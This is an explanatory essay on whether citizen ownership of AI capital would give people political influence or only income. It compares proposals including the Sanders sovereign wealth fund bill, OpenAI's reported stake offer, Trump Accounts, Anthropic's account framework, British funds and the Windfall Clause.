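# Broad ownership of AI capital: would it give citizens influence or only income?

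## Why might owning capital matter once work no longer gives people influence?

Proposals for broad ownership of AI capital would make most citizens part-owners of the companies, data centres and robots that may one day do most paid work. Some would set up a public investment fund that pays everyone a dividend. Others would give each person an account holding shares, and still others would rely on AI developers to keep promises to share very large profits. Economists and philosophers worked out the basic idea in the middle of the twentieth century, mostly because they were worried about automated factories.

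Proposals for broad ownership of AI capital respond to two losses. A person whose job disappears loses a wage. If nearly everyone's job disappears, people also lose leverage, meaning the ability to get something from others because one can withhold, block or damage what they need. A cheque can replace a wage, but it is much less clear that owning shares can replace leverage. Without leverage, people also have no way to make sure that the cheques keep coming.

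### Where ordinary people's leverage came from

An employer who needs workers has to offer them something. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what AI does to political incentives, gives the example of Silicon Valley companies that cook for their engineers and wash their clothes. The companies pay for this because a competitor might otherwise hire the engineers. Workers can also use their employer's need for them by striking, which costs the owners money every day until they settle.

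States have also needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they relied on their subjects for labour, taxes and military service. A government that wants a skilled workforce builds schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police officers, who can refuse orders.

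Most of this leverage works without anyone deliberately using it. A government funded by income tax collects more when citizens become more productive, so it has a financial reason to pay for roads, courts and clinics. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on citizens may matter even more than elections, though it is less visible.

### What happens when nobody needs the work

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human wants fairly well today but are not guaranteed to keep doing so. People influence these systems partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If machines take over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A union cannot threaten a company that can use machines instead of its members, and consumers without wages have little to spend.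 AI systems may also pursue the harmful outcomes that economies and states already reward, and do so more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system then spreads to others, as when a company uses its growing wealth to lobby for rules that make it wealthier still. In their account, people eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle even to feed themselves, without any AI system having rebelled.

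The milder version of this future is the most relevant to ownership. In it, people stay rich or get richer while their say in economic decisions shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that government redistribution, a universal basic income (a regular unconditional cash payment to everyone) or capital ownership could keep people comfortable, so they think people could own capital and still be disempowered. They worry even more about redistribution through the state. A government that once depended on its citizens' taxes would instead provide the money they live on, so citizens would lose leverage over the government and it would gain leverage over them.

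This argument describes mechanisms that no data yet show at work. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that American workers have received about 60 percent of national output for over a century, through electrification and the computer. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. That criticism of the forecast is fair, but it does less to weaken the conditional claim on which the case for broad ownership depends, that people would lose leverage if machines no longer required their labor.

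Drago and Laine draw evidence from rentier states, whose governments live largely on income from a resource such as oil. A ruler with that income has little financial reason to educate people. Drago and Laine expect this incentive to be stronger for governments and companies that earn their money from AI, since oil still takes some human labour to extract and eventually runs out. They suggest watching tax receipts for signs of the change. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

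The record of oil states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed desperately poor. (The Democratic Republic of the Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, is a weaker one because its minerals are largely untapped and war explains much of its poverty.) The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain the difference by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy their people off with welfare. If they are right, Omanis had leverage from the threat of revolt rather than from their work.

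Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still give citizens influence under advanced AI, because a state with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones could spot and crush a revolt early. They put more hope in democracy. The obvious model is Norway, which has an oil fund worth over $300,000 per citizen and shows that a democracy can share out a windfall while it still needs its people. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and it still gets most of its public revenue from other sources, in an economy where Norwegians work. No country has tried this under full automation, a state in which machines can do every economically valuable task without human work.

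### Why the income would go to owners

The part of national income that goes to owners of assets and not to workers is the capital share. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a simple model to work out when it would rise. They write a country's output as

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

Here *Y* is output, *K* is physical capital (buildings and machines, including computer chips and robots), *H* is human mental work and *AI* is the work of AI software. The inner function, *G*, combines human and AI work into one supply of instructions. The outer function, *F*, combines those instructions with the machines that carry them out. Growiec and colleagues assume that neither machines nor instructions can produce goods without the other. When production requires both inputs, the scarcer one earns more.

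The outcome then depends on *G*. If AI remains a tool that needs a person to use it, people become the bottleneck as AI becomes plentiful, and workers keep a stable share of income. Something similar happens if AI can fully take over some essential tasks but not others. Workers move into the remaining tasks, which limit output, so in the long run they still get paid, although owners of AI may do very well in the meantime. The workers' share falls towards zero only if AI can do every essential task, and the share of physical capital then rises towards the whole of income.

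In that last case, the share that goes to AI software also falls towards zero, because software can be copied onto any suitable hardware while chips and robots stay scarce. Growiec and colleagues expect the software share to rise first, perhaps steeply. Their model also leaves out monopoly power, which might let a dominant AI developer keep high profit margins for a long time. Still, it matters which part of AI citizens own, because a stake in a famous developer could turn out to be worth less than a stake in the data centres it rents.

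A rising capital share matters more because most people own little capital. Everyone has exactly one brain, as Growiec and colleagues point out, but there is no such limit on how many shares a person can own. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), the poorer half of American households held 1.1 percent of these assets in the first quarter of 2026. The richest 0.1 percent held $13.3 trillion of them, according to Federal Reserve figures for the same quarter. In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1 percent held $28.3 trillion and the next 9 percent held $20.9 trillion. These figures include shares in private corporations as well as publicly traded ones.

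Retirement saving spreads ownership of capital somewhat more widely. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) reports that 58 percent of families owned some stock in the Federal Reserve's 2022 household survey, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts. The richest 1 percent hold only about 12 percent of the total in defined-contribution pensions, the workplace plans in which each worker builds up an individual pot, according to Federal Reserve data. But the amounts at the bottom are small. Beren gives a median of $12,600 for the lower half, and few of the families who own stock could live on it for a year.

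### Property-owning democracy

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, Meade (1964), a British economist who later won a Nobel Prize, asked what people would do if output per hour became enormous and nearly all of it went to a few owners. In British figures for 1959, the 5 percent of people with the highest incomes received 66 percent of all income from property but only 17 percent of all earnings. Earnings made up 85 percent of personal income, so this group received 24 percent of the total. If automation cut earnings to 75 percent, the group would receive 29 percent. Extending the calculation to zero earnings gives 66 percent, without any change in who owns what. Meade imagined a country of a few immensely rich owners and a mass of butlers and kitchen maids, and called it the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise.

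Meade was unimpressed by the usual remedies. He thought high minimum wages would leave fewer people in work. A welfare state that taxed the rich to top up the incomes of the poor could equalise incomes, but the high tax rates would discourage work and investment. It would also leave the ownership of property unchanged, and Meade thought that property gives power apart from the income it yields. Someone with savings can live on them for a while, and so can turn down a bad offer from an employer or defy an official, while someone without property depends on a wage or a benefit. Meade therefore wanted economists to look seriously at socialist ownership by the state and at a "property-owning democracy", in which every citizen would own a moderate amount of capital. The phrase came from the British Conservative Noel Skelton, and Williamson and O'Neill (2009), in *Property-Owning Democracy and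 the Demands of Justice*, repeat a suggestion that Meade was inverting a conservative slogan.

Growiec and colleagues compare a universal basic income, funded by a tax on capital, with universal basic capital, which gives every person their own income-bearing assets. In their model, the two can produce the same distribution of after-tax income if the government raises the basic income in line with capital income. Universal basic capital has the practical advantage that the income from it rises automatically. Any other advantage of ownership must come from what owners can do besides receive income, so the point about power matters more than it may seem to.

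Meade expected insurance companies and investment trusts to pool everyone's modest holdings and specialists to choose the investments, so citizens would not run companies themselves. Their capital would give them the power to say no because they could live off it, which in practice often means selling some of it. The modern version conflicts with this. Growiec and colleagues hold that citizens should not be able to transfer or accumulate their basic capital, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. Meade also knew that equal ownership would not stay equal by itself, since small fortunes earn lower returns than large ones and the rich tend to marry the rich. A ban on sales would deal with that problem, but citizens would lose the option of selling capital to support themselves, which made them independent in Meade's version. They would still receive a dividend, but a basic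 income would also give them a regular payment.

The American philosopher John Rawls took the term "property-owning democracy" from Meade and gave it a more political purpose. Rawls thought everyone should have a roughly equal chance to use their political rights, and argued that a capitalist welfare state cannot provide this, however generous its benefits, so long as a few people own most of the productive property. In a passage that Williamson and O'Neill quote, he explains that a property-owning democracy should stop a few people from running the economy and, through it, political life. The government would do this by spreading assets and education at the start of each period, not just topping up incomes at the end.

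Much of Rawls's argument concerns the top of the wealth distribution. He wanted heavy taxes on inheritance, public money for political parties, and limits on private money in politics. He did not expect dispersed shareholding to protect democracy by itself. A scheme that gives everybody a small stake and leaves the largest fortunes alone would do little of what he wanted. For example, if the poorer half of American households doubled their shareholdings, they would still have only about 2 percent of the total.

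Rawls also offered no evidence that the arrangement would work. No country has ever had a property-owning democracy of this kind, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later essay collection on the subject. Rawls compared economic systems as they would run if they worked well, and set aside whether they would in practice. That was a reasonable way to ask what justice requires, but it leaves open whether people who own a little capital gain any political influence from it.

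The American lawyer Louis Kelso supported universal share ownership for a different reason, mainly a concern with income. In *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958), Kelso and Adler claimed that capital produced about 90 percent of American wealth and that about 5 percent of households owned most of this capital. They rejected income tax as a remedy because it takes money from existing capitalists without creating new ones. They proposed instead, and developed the idea in *The New Capitalists*, that new owners be created as companies create new capital, so that families without savings could share in growth. A few years later, in *Equality of Economic Opportunity Through Capital Ownership*, Kelso and Hetter mocked the American anti-poverty law of 1964 for offering the poor only training for jobs that machines were about to take. They cited a scientist at the Rand Corporation, a research institute,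 who predicted that within 25 years 2 percent of the workforce could produce everything the country consumed. When that deadline passed in the early 1990s, workers were still receiving around 60 percent of output. Kelso may have been right about how much the machines produced, but his conclusion depended on technology that could also replace the people working with them. The machines of the time still needed workers, so workers were still paid, as the model of Growiec and colleagues would predict.

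### Four tests

Meade hoped that ownership would make people independent, Rawls that it would stop a few from running politics, and Kelso that it would pay. A single share certificate need not do all of this. Four questions help to tell a stake that gives its holder influence from one that only gives money:

1. Does it give income? The holder needs a cash-flow right, which is an owner's claim to dividends or other payments from an asset. The payments should also grow as the capital share grows, or they will soon look small.
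2. Does it give control over the company? A control right is an owner's power to vote on, direct, block or switch off what an asset does. Meade's small investors would have handed most of theirs to a fund manager.
3. Does it give weight in politics? Holders might become a constituency, a group with a shared interest that politicians or companies have reason to heed. They might also cash the dividend and never think about it.
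4. Is it secure against revocation, meaning any later act that removes the value of the stake? A government can seize shares, tax them heavily or let inflation eat the payments. A company can stop paying, or dilute its shareholders by issuing new shares to others, which shrinks the percentage that each existing holder owns. What counts is who could do these things, and what it would cost them. While states lived on their citizens' work, ruining the citizens was expensive, and it is a matter of dispute whether property rights would hold up without that protection.

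## What would the current proposals put in each citizen's hands?

Depending on the scheme, a citizen would get a cheque, a claim on a state fund or shares in their own name. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main ideas by how much control over capital each would give people. Trammell and Ho work at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, and they use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that comes with fully capable robots. They leave aside how a government would raise the money and how much. The remaining question is whether to give people money or control over machines, which resembles the old argument over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps.

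### From charity to shares

Philanthropy gives people the least control. In Trammell and Ho's version, the owners of the robots pay something to everyone else each year, and each keeps paying because the others would stop cooperating with anyone who quit. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on this, since one renegotiation among the rich could end it. A windfall pledge is a more formal kind of giving, in which a developer promises to give away part of its profits or shares if they become extremely large. Its strength depends on whether anyone can enforce it.

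Under a universal basic income, citizens would control the capital that funds their cheques only by voting for politicians, who tax and regulate the companies that do business in the country. Universal basic services, such as free housing and food, would leave them in much the same position.

With a citizens' wealth fund, the state owns part of the companies. It can vote as a shareholder as well as pass laws, and its dividends keep arriving if a company moves abroad. Citizens still act only through the state. Universal basic capital removes that step, because people vote their own shares and the company pays them directly. (The scale also has a further step, physical control over the machines, which none of the live proposals includes.)

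Trammell and Ho admit that ownership schemes can't be ranked simply by how much control they give. A democratic state that votes a large block of shares aggressively might get more out of a company than millions of scattered owners would, and shares can come without votes. Trammell and Ho still think that any state fund or capital scheme "unambiguously" gives more control than a basic income. That seems too strong, because control depends more on a proposal's terms than on its label. Someone whose account holds an index fund, which buys a slice of every company on a list, normally leaves the voting to the fund's manager. That person has no more say over an AI company than someone who receives a basic income, although they do own a stake that the company cannot escape by relocating.

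### Half of every large AI company

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. The bill would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Each company would have to issue enough new shares to the Treasury to give the government a 50% stake.

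*An End to AI Competition?*, a hostile analysis from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, explains how a company would pay the tax. A company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the government rather than hand over 50 existing ones, so the government would hold 100 out of 200. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but a founder who had owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent. Shareholders would therefore pay for the fund through dilution, and the company would spend no cash.

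The drafting protects the public's half unusually well. The Treasury would receive every class of share in proportion, so if founders hold shares with extra votes, it would get as many of those as they do. Whenever a company later issued shares, even to staff, it would owe the Treasury a matching number. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business. A company that reincorporated abroad to escape the tax would still count as American if enough of its owners or operations stayed the same.

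A trust fund in the Treasury would hold these shares, and citizens would own none of them. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would place as many directors on each company's board as its shares allowed, and those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. This proposal would take far more control from the present owners than any other current proposal, but that control would go to the commission rather than to citizens.

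The right to be paid is much weaker. The Senate bill authorises Congress to appropriate 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs. In American budgeting, an authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would have to pass another law to release the money. It could then send out cheques, or spend the money on health care, education or housing. A citizen who received nothing could not claim a particular sum under the bill.

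It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its stock, but the bill says only that no payout may require a sale. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, and acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Because the fund would own half of each class of share, a company that paid it a dividend would have to pay the other owners the same amount. For the fund to pay the public $350 billion a year, or 5 percent of the $7 trillion Sanders expects it to be worth, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion.

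Sanders is the bill's only sponsor. The last action listed on BillTrack50's page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), is its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Congressional Research Service (2026) adds in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

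### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund. The company intends to give every citizen a stake, including people with no investments, according to a quotation in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The Decoder reports that the fund would hold long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy, so its value would not depend on OpenAI alone.

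In July 2026, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (The Next Web, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had proposed giving 5 percent of itself to the U.S. government through such a fund. OpenAI would donate the shares, which would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors put on the company in March. Under the plan, other developers would make similar donations. The report named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possibilities, but none of them had commented publicly.

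Almost every question about control is unsettled, including who would run the fund, what votes the shares would carry, and how they would fit with the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that legally controls the company and owns 26 percent of its stock. Even with full voting rights, a 5 percent holder could not outvote the foundation. There is also no sign yet of the protection against dilution that Sanders wrote into his bill. Without it, the fund's percentage stake would shrink as OpenAI issued new shares to raise money.

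A person familiar with the talks described them to Axios as very preliminary in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Axios also thought that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, and some investors dismissed the offer as a publicity stunt. President Trump likes the general idea and has spoken of giving the American public "pieces" of the companies. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), his version differs from Sanders's mainly because the stakes under discussion would be voluntary. Trump ordered work on a national wealth fund in February 2025, without mentioning AI. However, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one.

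The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, is a voluntary safety agreement whose reported terms include no shares, fund or dividend. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: internal controls on AI models, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. OpenAI's 5 percent was still only a reported offer in early December.

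### Accounts in people's own names

Congress has already enacted one scheme, creating Trump Accounts in July 2025. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, describe the accounts as an early form of what they want for everybody. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each eligible child, starting as early as July 2026. The money goes into the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. Nobody can withdraw anything until the child turns 18, after which the money can go towards education, a small business or a home.

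The child owns this account, whereas the Sanders bill offers no one such ownership. But if the investments earned 5 percent a year above inflation, the government's $1,000 would grow to only about $2,400 in 18 years, enough for an income of $120 a year. A family that also paid in the full $5,000 every year would give its child about $143,000. Such accounts make everyone an owner but can still widen the gap between rich and poor owners, which Meade and Rawls wanted widespread property to narrow.

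Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) proposes making these accounts permanent and extending them to young adults, then to workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and eventually to every adult of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain or to move for work. Anthropic would also let the accounts receive shares in AI companies. At present they can hold only index funds, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. Those funds can already give account holders considerable exposure to AI companies, because large companies with significant AI business make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500's value, according to the Congressional Research Service. The change would matter for shares in a developer outside the index, or for a gift of shares from a particular company.

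Anthropic does not promise such a gift. Its framework sets no amount per person, offers no percentage of Anthropic's own stock and does not settle who would vote any AI shares in the accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon, because small investments take many years to grow, and it wants to pair them with unemployment insurance and other income support. The framework includes wealth funds and basic income only as possibilities if unemployment passes all historical peaks, and Anthropic is not yet ready to advocate either.

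Trump Accounts might also hold the stakes that Washington has been discussing. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* cites a Semafor report that senior officials considered seeding the accounts with AI equity, and Axios mentions the same route for OpenAI's 5 percent. The owners would then be children, and adults whose jobs were at risk would get nothing directly unless Congress also adopted something like Anthropic's expansion.

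Nicolas Berggruen, an investor, and Nathan Gardels, an editor, want a wealth fund in which every citizen has an individual account. They admire Australia's compulsory retirement savings, which have reached nearly $4.2 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. But employers and employees fund those savings out of wages, so Berggruen and Gardels are looking for money that does not depend on anyone having a job.

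Berggruen and Gardels consider a "data dividend", a tax on companies that profit from the public's data. Consultants modelled a 1 percent tax on what large companies earn in California from user platforms, targeted advertising and sales of personal data. On 2021 figures, it would have raised $434 million a year, or about $11 per Californian. Berggruen and Gardels expect it would raise much more now, and suggest that companies might hand over shares instead of paying the tax. They also discuss opening the federal employees' savings plan to the public, with a small automatic deposit from the government. But they cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 saved, and people with so little savings cannot buy much capital. The plan still lacks the large source of public money or donated shares that it needs.

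Britain has already tried accounts for children through the Child Trust Fund, launched in 2003. The scheme opened 6.3 million accounts, which held £9 billion by April 2023, or roughly £1,400 each. The government had contributed £2 billion of that total. A later government ended the scheme in 2011 to save money. Children born afterwards got no account, but those who already had one kept it. An annual payment from the state lacks this protection, because a later government can stop it for existing recipients too.

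### Two British funds

Both British proposals would put the assets in a public fund. *Our Common Wealth*, from the centre-left think tank IPPR, proposes a Citizens' Wealth Fund that would turn part of the country's private and corporate wealth into shared public wealth. The fund would use its income to pay a "universal dividend" to all young people. The case for it rests on workers' falling share of income and the unequal ownership of capital, and does not depend on AI.

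In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026), a Labour member of parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains whenever public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help to create private value. Companies that want to build data centres in Britain need electricity above all, and Byrne reports that firms like Microsoft have been offered grid connections as late as 2033. A government that can speed this up can ask for shares in return. This gives it leverage, because it could withhold what the companies need. But the leverage belongs to the state rather than to individual citizens, and it lasts only as long as Britain has sites and power that the companies cannot easily find elsewhere.

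Byrne would start by expanding the UK Sovereign AI Fund, a venture fund that Britain launched in 2026. The Congressional Research Service puts the fund at £500 million, or about £7 per resident. Neither British proposal is government policy.

The table sets out the terms as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who gives up what | Who owns the assets | Who votes | Who gets paid | Can a citizen sell? | Status |
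|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Shareholders of large AI companies give up half, by dilution | A Treasury trust fund | A seven-member commission | The public, if Congress releases the money | No | In a Senate committee |
| OpenAI's 5 percent | OpenAI donates shares | A public fund that does not yet exist | Unsettled | Citizens, by a method not yet chosen | Unsettled | Reported talks, no announced deal |
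| Trump Accounts | Taxpayers give $1,000 per eligible child | The child | The index fund's manager | The child, from age 18 | Yes, from age 18 | Law |
| Anthropic's accounts | Unsettled; AI companies might contribute shares | The account holder | Unsettled | The account holder | Withdrawals for retraining, moving and similar costs | Company proposal |
| Berggruen and Gardels' accounts | Taxpayers, or technology companies through a tax or shares | Citizens, through accounts in a pooled fund | Probably the fund's managers | Account holders | Depends on the version | Think-tank proposal |
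| IPPR's fund | Private and corporate owners | A British public fund | The fund | All young people | No | Think-tank proposal |
| Byrne's fund | AI companies that use scarce public assets | A British public fund | The fund | The public | No | One politician's proposal |

### What the stakes would pay

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that his proposed fund would be worth $7 trillion at current prices and assumes it would pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion. Divided among about 342 million Americans, that is a little over $1,000 each, about what Alaska's oil fund paid each resident in 2025.

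By contrast, OpenAI's offer of a $42.6 billion stake would be worth about $125 per American as a one-time payment. If a fund instead kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value each year, each person would get about $6 a year.

The gap exists because Sanders would take ten times as large a share of each company, and the companies his bill covers are together worth about 16 times as much as OpenAI. If all of them donated 5 percent, as OpenAI hopes some of the others will, the annual payment would be about $100, which is far more than $6 but still too little to live on.

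Nobody could live on $1,000 either. To pay every American $20,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would have to be worth about $137 trillion, nearly 20 times Sanders's estimate. His office says the larger benefits would come later, if AI companies keep growing as fast as many analysts expect. Something like that growth would have to happen if AI did most paid work, because the income that now goes to wages would go to owners of capital. But the larger benefits would depend on that income going to the owners of these AI companies in particular. Until then, every proposal here would only supplement wages.

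### Basic capital or basic income?

A government could instead provide the payments by taxing companies and sending out cheques. Berggruen and Gardels object that a basic income is a handout that divides society into givers and takers and leaves people without the purpose that work gives them. They argue that capital ownership lets everyone earn a return and work toward the same goal. They add that a basic income does not address the cause of rising inequality identified by the economist Thomas Piketty: when the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy, those who already own capital grow richer relative to everyone else.

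Some of these arguments are weak. A person who lives on dividends has no more work to do than one who lives on a state cheque, so the loss of purpose is the same. The point about Piketty holds for a small basic income paid out of ordinary taxes, but not for one funded by a heavy tax on capital, because that tax lowers what rich owners keep. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, such a basic income can match basic capital. But every increase requires a vote, and the voters who want it may by then have lost the leverage that used to make governments listen.

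By that standard, the Sanders bill is a hybrid. The government would own capital that grows with the AI industry, so the fund would grow on its own, but the payment would depend on Congress every year, as a basic income does. Children with Trump Accounts, by contrast, securely own a very small amount.

Trammell and Ho question all of these plans by asking why people shouldn't receive cash and buy shares themselves, if capital gives them security. They offer three possible answers. People who grew up expecting wages might save too little. Concentrated ownership might let a few rich people dominate politics, so each person who holds some capital also helps protect others. And a big fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals can, perhaps in private companies that small investors cannot reach. The political danger is the most persuasive reason because it would remain even if everyone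 saved sensibly. But it only supports plans that would noticeably reduce concentration, which $125 per person would not do.

Trammell and Ho also warn against assuming that a basic income would collapse once people stopped working. Rich countries have for decades made large transfers to people whose labour employers do not value much, above all the elderly. This is evidence that governments can support people without needing their work. But pensioners vote, most of them worked for many years, and the taxpayers who support them expect to grow old themselves. It is harder to say how a government would treat a whole population it did not need, which may be why so many people who worry about AI want something more secure than a basic income.

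### Owners also take the losses

The value of a shareholder's stake depends on the value of the company, which could fall to zero. The Congressional Research Service compares AI investment with the American canal boom of the 1830s, British railway mania and the internet bubble of the late 1990s, and describes American share prices in August 2026 as historically high. Those earlier technologies all changed the economy, but each time investors put in too much money and prices fell. Sanders's $1,000 payment would depend on Congress, and would fall to $500 if AI companies lost half their value.

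Sanders's office answers that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But a fund that owns half of a company bears half of any fall in its value, and that would hurt citizens who had come to count on the payment. The fund would also share in any rise. The government took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and by July 2026 the shares had risen by nearly 400 percent, according to Axios.

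A decent argument for tying the stake to AI anyway is that it would work like insurance against losing one's job to a machine. If AI disappoints, most people keep their jobs and can do without the dividend. If it succeeds, the dividend grows as wages shrink.

The insurance fails if AI takes people's jobs but AI companies don't make the money. Competition might push their prices down to cost, or the profits might go to whoever owns the land, power stations and chips, as the model of Growiec and colleagues suggests for the long run. Something similar has already happened to software companies. The Congressional Research Service reports that AI coding tools cut revenue at some of them, and that investors sold off software shares in 2026 as a result. A programmer with savings in those companies could have lost both income and capital to the same technology. OpenAI's plan to hold assets across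 the whole economy would reduce this danger. So would a basic income, as long as the government is able and willing to tax whichever companies end up with the profits.

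## Can AI developers be held to a promise to share their profits?

A company can promise to share its profits without waiting for a legislature, and it can include people abroad, whom a national fund would leave out. But it might change its mind once the profits arrive. Whether anyone could stop it depends mostly on who has the right to sue and who can rewrite the promise.

### How the Windfall Clause would work

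*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the most detailed promise of this kind. An AI developer would sign a contract, long before it expected enormous profits, to donate part of them if they came. (OpenAI helped fund the research.) What the developer owed each year would depend on its pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Using a share of world output keeps the clause limited to profits that almost no company has ever earned, whereas a fixed dollar threshold would apply to more and more ordinary companies as the economy grew.

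The rates rise in brackets, like those of an income tax, and each rate applies only to the slice of profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Part of that slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit and would start to pay 20 percent only on profit above about $1.2 trillion. A few large technology companies earn enough to owe a little, but OpenAI and Anthropic are still far below the $120 billion threshold.

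Suppose a developer makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. On the next $2.412 trillion it owes 1 percent, or $24.12 billion, and on the remaining $2.32 trillion it owes 20 percent, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of the profit. That would be by far the largest corporate donation in history, but if ten billion people shared it equally, each would get about $49 a year.

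The brackets also apply to each company separately, so the total owed can be much smaller if several companies share the market. One developer with profits equal to 9 percent of world output would owe about 1.6 percent of world output. Ten developers with profits of 0.9 percent each would together owe 0.08 percent, one-twentieth as much, even though workers might have lost just as much income to machines.

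The money would go to a "distributor", an organisation that signs the contract with the developer and then spends or hands out the donations. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how it should be designed and whether poor countries should get more. They think everyone should have some voice in the distributor, and suggest that the public could elect some of its managers or individuals could challenge its decisions in court. But they also suggest giving developers some influence over the spending, to persuade them to sign.

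### What would make it binding?

American courts usually won't enforce a bare promise to make a gift, but they will enforce a contract in which each side gives something in return. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a properly drafted Windfall Clause could bind a company as a contract and would be hard for the company to challenge long after signing. The 1 percent bracket serves a legal purpose, because a company that has made small payments for years cannot easily claim, when the large ones fall due, that it never meant to be bound.

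If the company stopped paying, the distributor could sue as the other party to the contract. Ordinary people could sue only if the contract gave them that right. The company and the distributor could normally agree to change the terms, so the strength of the clause would depend on the distributor's independence. A distributor whose directors owed their positions to the company might well accept a lower rate.

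Shareholders might sue to stop the payments, since directors are supposed to act in the company's interest. Most of the relevant law is Delaware's, because many large American companies are incorporated there. Delaware courts generally defer to directors' business decisions but expect corporate gifts to be reasonable. For guidance, they have looked to the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10 percent of its taxable income. A large windfall would push the donation past that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge stock options that later make a chief executive rich.

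The estimated cost of such a promise is low. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion every year forever. With future payments discounted at 10 percent a year, the promise would cost $649 million in 2019. That is only about 60 percent more than the drug company Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. In return, the company might get goodwill, easier recruitment of idealistic researchers and less hostility from governments.

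This is the best argument for pledges, but it weakens as AI improves. If the chance of such profits were one in five, the same promise would cost $13 billion, and more if the profits were likely to arrive before 2060. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and described the project as time-sensitive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reached a similar conclusion from a model of companies racing to build powerful AI. It found that signing could raise every company's expected payoff, and in theory remove the incentive to cut corners on safety, while no company was clearly ahead. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Its new shareholders paid for the prospect of very large profits, and would probably not consider a promise to give away a fifth of them cheap.

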